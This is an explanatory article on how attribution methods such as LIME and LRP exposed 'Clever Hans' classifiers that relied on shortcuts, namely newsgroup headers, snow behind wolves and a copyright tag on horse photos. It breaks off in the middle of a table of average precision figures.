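# How explanation methods exposed Clever Hans classifiers, 2016 to 2019

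## Classifiers, test accuracy and explanations of single predictions

A Clever Hans classifier is a machine-learning model that gets good test results by using the wrong evidence. The name comes from a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in Berlin in the early 1900s but was responding to small movements of the people around it. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers found several such models by using methods that explain single predictions. These methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the model's answer. One text classifier sorted discussion-group messages by their headers rather than by the opinions in them. An image classifier identified photographs of horses by a copyright tag. Both scored well on the standard accuracy test because of how that test works.

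### What held-out accuracy measures

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image or a text, to one of several classes. An image classifier takes a photograph as a list of pixel values and computes a score for each class. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe this score as the amount of evidence for or against the class. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. Developers train the scoring rule on labelled examples instead of writing it by hand. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. For a picture of a cow, the procedure receives the image and the label "cow", but no information about which pixels show the cow.

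A model with enough internal numbers can memorise its examples, so developers keep part of the collection out of training and test the model on it. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct predictions on this reserved part. The split is usually random, so the two parts differ only in the particular examples they contain. This is enough to catch memorisation, because a model that had only stored its training photos would do badly on new ones.

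But a random split also copies the collection's peculiarities into both the training and test sets. If nearly all the cows in the collection stand on grass, nearly all the cows in the test photos do too, and responding to grass raises a model's test score. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) write in *Noise or Signal* that any correlation between images and labels that carries over to the test set can improve measured performance.

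Cows on grass are an example of a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the collected data but not in the situations the model is meant for. A model may not use the correlation, but if it relies on the feature instead of the intended evidence, the feature is a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) traces spurious correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world, where ducks are on water more often than pheasants are. Others come from the way people gathered the data, as when one photographer supplied all the duck pictures and signed them. The signature is an artifact, a trace of how someone collected or processed the data. Tags, message headers and the padding that software adds to make an image square are also artifacts.

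### A worked example

A hypothetical test set has 100 photos, 50 of cows and 50 of camels. In 95 of them the background matches the label (grass for cows, sand for camels), and in the other five it does not. A model that uses only the background gets 95 right.

A model that ignores backgrounds might recognise the animal in 80 of the photos and guess in the other 20, where the animal is small or half hidden. It would get about 90 right, so anyone choosing between the two models by held-out accuracy would choose the one that uses only the background. A third model that recognises the same 80 animals and uses the background for the 20 hard photos would be more accurate than either.

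We can tell the two classifiers apart by keeping the animals and shuffling the backgrounds, so that half the cows and half the camels stand on grass and the rest on sand. The classifier that relies on the background then gets 25 cows and 25 camels right, which is 50%, the same as random guessing.

| Test photos | Background only | Animal only | Animal, then background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As collected, 95 of 100 backgrounds agree | 95% | 90% | 99% |
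| Backgrounds shuffled evenly | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Only photos whose background disagrees | 0% | 90% | 80% |

The models differ most in the bottom row, which is based on five photos in the original test. That difference almost disappears in an average over 100 photos.

The data alone do not determine which of these models training produces. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. Testing on held-out pictures with the same layout cannot distinguish between these rules. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes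 appeared in other places.

Classifiers trained on photographs tend to use both the object and the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a real counterpart of the cow example, called Waterbirds, by pasting cut-out birds onto scenes of land or water. According to the dataset description in *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background in the training data. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A standard image network classified every training picture correctly, including those 56. On new pictures it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier that used only the background would have scored zero on that combination, so the network had learned something about birds but still relied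 heavily on the background.

The effect also occurs without pasted pictures. Xiao and colleagues used nine broad classes from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and trained models on versions with the object removed. These models were right around 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The researchers then tested ordinary ImageNet models on images with each object placed on a background from a random class. Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower than with a different background from the object's own class. Training on shuffled backgrounds made a model much less sensitive to background changes but lowered its accuracy on the original photos, so a developer who checks only held-out accuracy will conclude that this training made the model worse.

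Making models larger has not removed the problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that classify a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions. In one test, UrbanCars, the models had to identify the type of car in composed pictures where both the background and a second object could suggest the wrong answer. Three models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, between 83 and 85%, scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on the combinations of car type, background and object where they did worst. The lowest score is below the 50% expected from guessing between two types, so the misleading surroundings probably outweighed the car in those pictures. The number of parameters had almost no relation to the worst-case score, but models trained on larger and better filtered datasets tended to score higher.

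The prospects are better when the shortcut is known in advance. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report more than 90% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds combination, even when the training data contain no mismatched birds. They used synthetic images to separate what a model encodes about the object from what it encodes about the background, but they already knew that the background was what they needed to remove. Shuffling has the same limitation, since someone must first suspect that the model relies on the grass.

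### The horse

The people who investigated Clever Hans also had to find a cue that nobody could name. Hans tapped out answers to sums, dates and spelling questions with a hoof, for strangers as well as for his owner, Mr. von Osten. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, found no sign of a trick. Pfungst (1911) reported in *Clever Hans* that in later tests with number cards, the horse was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% when nobody present could see it. Hans was responding to the questioners' slight, unconscious head movements, and he stopped tapping when the head went up.

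Much of this applies to classifiers too. Hans's answers were right, and ordinary tests could not expose their source because the cue was always present. Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who led the investigation, thought that regular rewards of carrots and bread had taught the horse to watch for the questioner's movements. Training a classifier similarly favours correct answers, whatever they are based on. The method of detection also carries over. When Hans wore large blinders, he answered correctly in 89% of trials if he could see the questioner and in 6% if he could not. Pfungst also learned to make the movements deliberately and could then produce any response he wanted. The equivalent test for a classifier is to cut the suspected cue out of one picture, paste it into another, and see whether the answer changes.

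Other parts of the comparison fail. Hans took his cue from people who were present as he answered, so Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, concludes that whoever knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. A classifier gets no cue from an examiner. Its cue is in the photograph, so removing the cue means changing the photographs. By Pfungst's account, Hans also could not do arithmetic at all, whereas a classifier can combine a shortcut with proper evidence. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, applied the horse's name to image classifiers, but even their best-known example, the model that relied on a copyright tag, responded to the horse and rider in some pictures. It is therefore usually better to ask how much a model relies on a shortcut,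 and on which inputs, than to ask whether it is a Clever Hans.

### Attribution methods and heatmaps

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. The parts are usually words in a text, and pixels or small patches in an image. A heatmap, or relevance map, shows these scores as colours over the image. For a cow photo and the answer "cow", strong colours might lie on the animal or on the grass. A person who sees them on the grass can suspect that the classifier relies on it without having thought of grass beforehand, which the shuffling test would have required.

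There are three main ways to compute the scores. The first, which LIME uses, is to hide or change parts of the input and record how the model's output responds. The second is to take gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if each input value changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, obtained a map of such scores with a single backward pass through the network. The third, which Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) uses, is to pass the output score backwards through the model's layers, dividing it at each step until every pixel has a share.

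These procedures measure related but different things, so their maps may disagree. For instance, hiding a patch of grass means replacing it with something else, and grey paint may give a different result from a blur. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that every attribution method depends on such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features. They also warn against reading the scores as causal effects. A map that highlights the grass is a reason to test the classifier on a photo with the grass changed, which gives stronger evidence than the map.

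Even a heatmap that is accurate about the model shows only locations. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) includes a heatmap for a photo that a network labelled "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The strongest scores fall on the bird's head, around a black eye and a red stripe. The heatmap doesn't show whether the colour, the shape or both mattered, so viewers assume whichever seems natural.

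*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a harsher example, in which two maps of the same dog photo, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", look almost identical. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct class can make a model seem more sensible than it is. This objection is weaker against using maps to detect shortcuts than against using them to show that a model is sound. High scores on a copyright tag are useful evidence of a shortcut even if nobody can say what the model extracts from the tag, whereas high scores on the animal are much weaker evidence that the model has learned what the animal looks like.

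Whether the highlighted evidence is wrong depends on the task. In an example from Steinmann and colleagues, a model meant to classify waterbirds by their own features should ignore the water, but if the purpose is to sort the pictures by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird's features are spurious. The data and the heatmap could be the same in both cases, so someone has to specify the model's purpose before judging the evidence. A tag in the corner of a horse photo is easier to judge, since hardly anyone wants a horse detector that works by reading tags.

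## The newsgroup classifier that read message headers

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a model to sort messages into "Atheism" and "Christianity", and it classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly. The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of about 18,000 posts to internet discussion groups that many researchers had used to compare classifiers. When Ribeiro and colleagues computed which words had contributed most to one of the model's answers, the list included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either topic.

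"Re" marks the subject line of a reply. "Posting" and "Host" come from NNTP-Posting-Host, a header line that records the computer the author posted from. The model received each message, header included, as an unordered set of single words. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, a note on a code change in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, attributes this imbalance to the header appearing more often in some groups than in others.

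*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* (2016) describes a second classifier for these two groups, a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the answer. It scored 92.4%. Its test messages had the same quirk as the training messages, with "Posting" occurring in almost 20% of them but only twice in "Christianity".

A word that occurs in a fifth of the messages can't produce 94% accuracy by itself. Ribeiro and colleagues found that without the headers, the classifier used the names of frequent posters, such as "Keith". scikit-learn's documentation page *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* shows something similar for a simpler model that had to tell four groups apart. The model's ten most informative words for the atheism group include "keith", "livesey" and "caltech", but also "atheists" and "god". Its F-score, an accuracy-like measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.88,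 and fell to 0.78 when the developers stripped headers, signatures and quoted text from the test messages. The score was 0.73 when they stripped the training messages too, but that figure came from a different type of model. Guessing among four groups would give about 0.25, so these models also had plenty of evidence from the text itself.

The scikit-learn developers could print their list because their model stores a number for every word and class. The classifier in the 2016 paper was a support vector machine that scores a new message by its similarity to stored training messages, so it has no such numbers to print. Reading the messages did not reliably reveal the problem either. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study whose participants looked at many classification mistakes on this collection without noticing it. They add that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers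 with the same fault. Unlike the husky and wolf classifier in the same paper, the newsgroup classifier was not designed to fail.

### How LIME computes an explanation

The LIME method (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) produced the word list. It needs only a way to send inputs to a classifier and record the outputs. For a given input, it finds a simple rule that gives nearly the same outputs as the classifier on similar inputs.

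LIME first represents the input as parts that people can understand. A message with 150 different words becomes a list of 150 ones, and changing a one to a zero deletes that word. For an image, the parts are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look similar, and a zero turns the patch grey. LIME converts each list back into a message or image before querying the classifier, so the classifier can use different features internally.

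The next step is to make several thousand altered copies. For each copy, LIME draws at random how many words to keep and then which ones. The classifier returns a probability for the class in question, say "Atheism", for every copy. Copies that resemble the original count for more in what follows. If x is the original, z a copy and D the distance between them, the copy's weight is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

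where σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues used cosine distance, which in this setting depends only on the share of words kept. With σ at 0.25, for instance, a copy with nine tenths of the words has a weight of 0.96, a copy with half of them 0.25, and a copy with one tenth 0.0006.

The simple rule, g, assigns a number to each word and adds up the numbers of the words present. LIME looks for the g with the smallest value of

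Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum measures how far the rule's output g(z) is from the classifier's output f(z) across all the copies. The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. It is zero if the rule uses at most K words and infinite otherwise, which limits the explanation to K words.

Finding the best K words exactly would require trying an enormous number of combinations. LIME instead selects them with Lasso, a type of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty decreases, words enter the rule one after another until there are K of them. Lasso also shrinks the remaining weights too much, so LIME uses it only to choose the words, then refits their weights by least squares and gives those weights as the explanation.

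Suppose a message has only two words, "Posting" and "evidence", which allows four copies:

| Words kept | Classifier's output for "Atheism" | 0.1 + 0.7 for "Posting" + 0.1 for "evidence" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "Posting" only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "evidence" only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

"Posting" raises the output by 0.7 whether or not "evidence" is present, and "evidence" raises it by 0.1 either way. These are therefore their weights, and the constant is 0.1, the output for the empty message. This rule fits all four copies exactly, so the closeness weights make no difference. If K were 1, Lasso would keep "Posting".

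Anyone can test weights like these by deleting words from a message and running the classifier again. In an example from an April 2016 blog post, *LIME*, the random forest gave one message a probability of 0.57 for "Atheism", and the explanation assigned 0.14 to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP". Deleting both header words should then lower the probability to 0.31. The forest's actual output was close to that, which changed its answer.

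Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models when they knew which words the models used. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME's explanations recovered between 90 and 98% of those words, compared with 17 to 21% for random picks. A greedy method, which repeatedly deletes the most influential word until the prediction changes, recovered less than half of them for the decision trees, because deleting a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. LIME's results are good, but the test was easy because LIME returns a short list of words and these models used at most ten per prediction.

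Explaining one prediction by querying the model on 5,000 copies took about three seconds on a laptop for a 1,000-tree forest, but around ten minutes for Google's Inception image network. Gradient explanations, which other researchers later applied to the same newsgroup data, need only one backward pass.

### Choosing which explanations to read

Each explanation covers one message, and nobody will read thousands of them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure called submodular pick, which chooses a small number of explanations for a person to inspect. It first explains every message, then calculates each word's importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across all the explanations. It scores a set of explanations by adding up the importance of every word that appears in at least one of them, counting each word once. An explanation that contains only words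 already covered therefore adds nothing to the score.

For example, suppose there are four explanations in which every listed word has a weight of 1. The first lists "Posting" and "Host", the second "Posting", "Host" and "Re", the third only "Posting", and the fourth "Keith" and "writes". "Posting" has an importance of √3, or about 1.73, "Host" has 1.41, and the other three words have 1 each. The procedure picks the second explanation first because its words have the highest total importance (about 4.15). It then picks the fourth, which adds 2, while the others add nothing. A person with time for two explanations therefore sees all five words, whereas two explanations chosen at random might have shown only "Posting" and "Host".

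Picking the explanation that adds the most value at each step may miss the best possible set, but it guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that set's value. The guarantee depends on submodularity, which means that an explanation never adds more value to a selection after it has grown than it would have added before.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure with simulated readers. They added ten artificial words to product reviews. Each word was twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both in the final test. They trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on the validation data and by at least 5 points on the final test. The simulated reader distrusted any artificial word that appeared in an explanation and chose the forest with fewer suspect predictions. LIME with submodular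 pick led to the right choice most often, and its advantage over random selection was largest when the reader saw few explanations.

The importance formula gives more weight to words that affect many messages. This helps catch a shortcut like "Posting", but the selection could easily miss one that affects only a handful of messages. The procedure also needs parts that recur across inputs, as the word "Posting" does across messages. A patch of one photo has no obvious counterpart in another, and the researchers left that problem for later work.

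### The crowd-worker experiments

To test the newsgroup classifier on other text, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. They compared the original classifier with one trained on a version of the newsgroup data with many of the unsuitable words removed by hand. The original scored higher on held-out newsgroup messages, 94.0% to 88.6%, but lower on the web pages, 57.3% to 69.0%. A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would have picked the original, which did only a little better than guessing on the web pages.

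The 11.7-point gap between the two classifiers on the same web pages is better evidence of the harm from the unsuitable words than the fall from 94.0 to 57.3% is. Web pages differ from discussion posts in many ways, and the cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 points on them.

The researchers then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each saw six messages with explanations of up to six words from both classifiers, side by side. There were 100 workers for each combination of explanation method and selection method, and the percentages that chose the cleaned classifier were:

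| Explanation method | Random messages | Submodular pick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy deletion | 68% | 75% |
| LIME | 80% | 89% |

All four results are above the 50% expected from guessing. The selection of messages mattered nearly as much as the explanation method. No group saw the messages without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done with only the text and predictions. The task was easier than finding an unknown fault, since the workers knew they had to choose between two classifiers and could compare the word lists directly.

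A second experiment was closer to debugging. In the first round, ten workers each saw ten explanations of the original classifier, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers then retrained the classifier once for each worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked. Five new workers inspected each of these ten classifiers, which led to 50 more, and a third round produced 250. None of the workers knew about the web pages.

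With submodular pick, average accuracy on the web pages rose from 57% to about 74%, 5 points higher than with the hand-cleaned version. Each path through the three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work. The workers removed about 200 words per path, compared with 157 when they saw randomly chosen messages. At least half of them agreed on 174 of the 200 words.

This is probably the paper's strongest result for anyone who wants to repair a classifier, because the classifier improved on data from a different source. The result also depended on convenient conditions, since the unsuitable evidence consisted of separate words that a layperson could recognise and the researchers could delete from the training data without damaging the rest of the message.

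### Limits and instability

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of their method. First, showing some patches of an image and greying out others cannot reveal every reason for a prediction. If a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", no selection of patches explains the label, because the tint is in every patch. Second, a classifier may be so non-linear, even close to the chosen input, that no weighted sum describes it well.

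A change to the two-word example shows the second problem. Suppose the classifier's output is 0.9 when both words are present and 0.1 in the other three cases. If all four copies count equally, the best weighted sum gives each word 0.4 and is wrong by 0.2 on every copy. A reader would conclude that each word contributes by itself, when neither has any effect alone. The researchers suggested showing the user a measure of how well the rule fits the copies. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces the weighted sum with a non-linear rule, which had smaller errors than LIME on every dataset and classifier tested. However, non-linear rules are usually harder to read than a short list of words, which is what the crowd workers used.

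Two LIME runs on the same message can give different explanations because each run uses different random altered copies. The researchers were too optimistic about this problem when they wrote that the closeness weights made LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise." *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) was an early study of this variation. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 runs on a single case from a breast cancer dataset. Each run selected five features, but only three features appeared consistently. The paper attributes the variation to the random copies and to Lasso, which makes LIME more likely to select irrelevant features.

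More copies help but don't always solve the problem. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found that for film reviews, with fewer than 4,000 copies, small changes in the number of copies led to very different explanations. *GLIME* (2023) still found notable differences between two runs with 16,384 copies each. The closeness weights may be partly responsible. With a very narrow kernel, most copies have weights near zero, so the result depends on the few close to the original. If σ were 0.05 instead of 0.25 in the earlier calculation, even a copy with four fifths of the words would have a weight of about 0.01. *GLIME* avoids this by building the weights into the sampling, so it draws close copies more often.

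Measurements of LIME's stability from 2026 are mixed. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, and the rankings of the ten most important patches had an average agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME was more stable in this test than two variants that fill hidden patches with realistic content. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) found much poorer stability on sequences of logged events. Stability varied strongly with the type of classifier, and for a neural network it fell as the sequences became longer (a correlation of −0.66).

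These findings are compatible if the strongest features tend to recur from run to run while the weaker ones change, as the breast cancer example also suggests. A dominant shortcut would then appear in most runs, but the fifth or sixth word on a list would be unreliable.

*Green LIME* (2025) identifies instability as the most frequent criticism of LIME. Fixing the random seed gives the same explanation every time, but this only hides the variation, since another seed might have given a different list. Running LIME several times and comparing the rankings is more informative. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does this by averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of runs.

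*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent assessment and counts more than 21,000 papers that cite the original LIME paper. It sorts LIME's problems into five groups: explanations that are not local enough, a poor fit to the classifier, results that users find hard to interpret, instability, and long running times. Fixing one can worsen another. The paper also notes that when explanations vary, a user can't tell whether LIME or the classifier is the cause. For a single suspected word, a user can avoid this problem by deleting the word and querying the classifier again, as in the test with "Host" and "NNTP". This measures the word's effect on that message without random copies.

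## The husky and wolf classifier that was trained to fail

In the same 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues described a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photo. The problem with the header words was an accident, but of this classifier they wrote, "We trained this bad classifier intentionally". They wanted to know whether people would notice the fault, first without LIME's explanations and then with them.

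### How the researchers built the fault

The researchers picked 20 training photos by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran each photo through Google's pre-trained Inception network and kept the output of its first max-pooling layer, an early stage that keeps the strongest response to a simple pattern in each small area of the image. They then trained a logistic regression on these outputs to tell wolves from huskies. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability.

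This design probably made snow easy to learn. Such early layers respond mostly to edges and colours, and they preserve the position of each response, so the regression could give weight directly to brightness near the bottom of the photo. Recognising a muzzle would have required combining edges whose positions change between photos. Each photo also supplied far more numbers than there were photos in the training set, so many different sets of weights would have fitted the 20 labels.

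The researchers checked the result on 60 more photos. The classifier labelled a photo "wolf" if it had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. "Snow" is therefore not quite an accurate description of what the classifier had learned, and it might also have labelled a husky on a pale beach as a wolf.

Ribeiro and colleagues did not report the husky classifier's accuracy on the 60 photos, so there is no test score to compare with the newsgroup classifier's 94%.

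### What the students noticed

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, because the researchers wanted people who already knew about spurious correlations. Each student saw ten photos with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. The classifier labeled one wolf a husky because there was no snow behind it, and one husky a wolf because it stood on snow.

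The students answered three questions: whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart. They then saw the same ten photos with LIME explanations and answered again. For the misclassified husky, the explanation highlighted patches of snow. Three evaluators read the answers independently and decided by majority whether each student had identified the shortcut.

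| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase in the second row is too large to attribute to chance. The table gives only totals, but at most two students can have stopped naming snow, because only two didn't name it at the end. If both did, 15 others must have started naming it. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 2 would occur about 0.2% of the time.

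The fall in trust is less certain. Seven students may have lost trust while nobody gained it, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But all ten may have lost trust while three others gained it, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

The students' trust depended on more than whether they spotted the snow. Before the explanations, 17 students distrusted the classifier but only 12 named snow, so at least five had another reason. The classifier's two mistakes in ten photos would have been enough reason to distrust it. After the explanations, 25 students named snow and three still trusted the classifier, so at least one student who named snow trusted it anyway.

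It is hard to say how much of the change came from LIME, because no group looked at the photos twice without explanations. The students also got a second look at the photos, and hearing the same questions again may have suggested to them that they had missed something. They could have found the rule from the photos alone, since the classifier predicted "wolf" for every photo with snow and for no others. Nearly half had suggested snow before seeing the explanations, and some of the rest might have done so on a second look. Still, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that students were much more certain about the snow after seeing the explanations, and a second look alone seems unlikely to have raised the count from 12 to 25.

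The trust question has a different problem, which is that the right answer was "no" both times, so explanations that made students suspicious of every classifier would have produced the same result. Including a sound classifier for comparison would have shown whether this had happened. The newsgroup experiment was better designed in this respect because the crowd workers had to choose between a worse classifier and a better one.

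The choice of photos also affects how well the result generalizes. Submodular pick, the procedure for choosing which explanations to read, did not yet work for images, and the researchers chose the ten photos themselves, including one wolf without snow and one husky on snow. Someone checking a real classifier would rarely see both exceptions in such a small sample. If 5% of the photos in a collection broke the pattern, split evenly between the two kinds, ten photos drawn at random would include at least one of each only about 5% of the time.

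This could make the study overstate or understate LIME's benefit. With fewer exceptions, fewer people would guess the rule unaided, so explanations would have more room to help. But people would also see fewer cases like the husky on snow, where the explanation shows what caused the wrong answer. A highlighted patch of snow is easier to excuse when the classifier has correctly identified a wolf.

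The study therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that explanations helped people who knew about spurious correlations to name one shortcut. That shortcut was visible, covered a large part of the photo and had an everyday name. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small and wanted further experiments, particularly with real machine-learning services.

### Whether LIME can hide snow

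LIME measures the importance of a patch by hiding it, and Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, questioned whether this works for snow. They used the photo of the misclassified husky with a different classifier, the full Inception v3 network, which labelled it "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They divided the photo into 11 patches and filled each hidden patch with its own average colour, which they describe as LIME's usual practice. A hidden patch of snow therefore becomes off-white and still looks like snow.

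This kind of hiding barely affected the network. With every patch but one filled in, the probability of "Eskimo dog" was still 77%. When Sokol and Flach filled the same patches with black instead, that probability dropped to 9%, and "Siberian husky" came first with 59%. The same two patches remained the most important in the explanation, but in reverse order. Sokol and Flach concluded that the sensitivity to fill colour casts doubt on the importance of snow in the original example.

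Their measurements are a good reason to try more than one fill colour, but they do little to undermine the original example. Inception v3 was not trained on the 20 selected photos, so there is no particular reason to expect it to treat snow as a sign of a wolf. The researchers also had evidence besides LIME that the original classifier used snow, since they had built the pattern into its training photos and then seen its answers follow that pattern in 60 others. And if hidden snow still looks like snow, LIME should tend to underestimate its importance, which would not explain why LIME highlighted the snow here. Underestimation is a serious problem when searching for an unknown shortcut, because a pale background could get a low score even if the classifier relies on it.

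### A partial reproduction

For a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, van Busschbach (2023) rebuilt the classifier but did not repeat the study with students. The original photos and several of the settings were unavailable. Van Busschbach replaced the photos with 15 of wolves with snow in the lower half and 15 of huskies without it, all from Google Images, then trained the classifier on ten of each and tested it on the other five. The logistic regression used the pixels' colour values directly, 49,152 numbers per photo, instead of Inception's features.

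This classifier got seven of the ten test photos right, but called two huskies wolves and one wolf a husky. The test photos followed the same pattern as the training photos, so a classifier that had fully learned the snow rule would have got all ten right. The photo of the misclassified wolf had only a small area of white at the bottom, which van Busschbach thought was too little to trigger the answer "wolf".

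The thesis includes explanations for three photos:

- For a wolf on snow, LIME highlighted snowy patches in the lower half, but also the wolf's brown leg. Most of the wolf photos had part of a brown wolf in about that position, so the classifier may have picked up a second shortcut that nobody had intended.
- For a husky on snow, which the classifier called a wolf, LIME again highlighted snow, along with a white patch at the upper left. Some of the training wolves had snow all around them.
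- For a husky without snow, LIME highlighted nothing, because every patch had a weight of zero.

The explanation was blank because the classifier answered "husky" for every altered copy, which left LIME with no differences to explain. Greying out patches can remove white from a photo but never adds any. LIME normally works with the classifier's probability, which would still have varied a little between copies. The thesis describes using only the predicted label, so the blank result probably reflects this version of LIME more than the original. Still, neither version can highlight missing snow when a classifier answers "husky" because snow is absent.

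The explanations also changed somewhat with the random seed, with the number of altered copies (1,000, 4,000 or 5,000), and when the fill colour changed from grey to black, but snow was still recognisable as the main influence each time. Van Busschbach concluded that LIME had exposed the fault but was too unstable to find subtler ones. The two explanations that showed snow give decent support to the first claim. The second is plausible, but the thesis did not test any subtler faults.

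### How the story changed in retelling

Some later accounts treat the classifier as an honest attempt that went wrong. One is a report by the University of California, Irvine, where Singh worked, on a talk he gave there in 2017. According to the report, one of Singh's students made a wolf and dog classifier in a few hours, and it seemed to work at first but turned out to be detecting snow. The report doesn't mention that the fault was deliberate. The omission may be the writer's rather than Singh's, since the paper states this plainly.

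The husky classifier shows that a model can learn a shortcut when someone selects the training photos to contain it. It does not show how often this happens by accident. If a student had trained the classifier in good faith, the case would show, as the newsgroup classifier does, that such faults arise in ordinary work and that LIME can uncover one that nobody suspected.

*Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME* (2020), a paper about identifying electronic devices from their stray radio signals, goes further and describes a classifier that did extremely well on its training data but poorly "when used in practice". Ribeiro and colleagues did not report using the classifier in practice. They reported only the 60 extra photos and the study with students.

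Other retellings changed smaller details. Grassal (2018), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models via Local Linear Approximations*, put the huskies on snow instead of the wolves and gave the classifier perfect validation scores, which the original paper does not report. Grassal still presented the set-up as a demonstration and asked readers to imagine it happening by accident. Even the slides that Ribeiro and colleagues presented in November 2016 put the students' results under the heading "Did ML experts notice it?", which made the students sound slightly more expert than they were.

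*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses the case as an example of a "Clever Hans" predictor. The label fits the classifier's behaviour, but the people who trained it chose the cue in advance, whereas Hans's questioners cued him unknowingly.

FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Explainable AI* (2025), teaching material for schools, also swaps the animals' backgrounds. Pupils look at photos of huskies on snow and wolves in the woods, and try to work out which pattern a model might learn instead of the animals' features. The model then labels a husky without snow as a wolf. The swap does no harm here, because the material presents the photos as an exercise and makes no claim about the 2016 experiment.

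## The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

Nobody deliberately introduced the fault in the horse classifier. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) examined how much two kinds of image classifier depend on an object's surroundings. In one heatmap of a horse photo, nearly all the relevance lay in the bottom left corner. They looked closely and found a small copyright tag there. A preprint of the paper had appeared in December 2015 under the first author's earlier surname, Bach.

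The photo came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 images with labels for 20 classes, such as horse, boat and person. One image can have several labels, so a classifier gives each class a separate score. Researchers compare classifiers on this benchmark by average precision. For the class "horse", they rank all test photos by their horse score, and average precision is higher when the horse photos are nearer the top. It is 100% if every horse photo ranks above every photo without a horse.

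One of the two classifiers was a neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that was still competitive when there were few training photos. Their average precision on some of the classes was:

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
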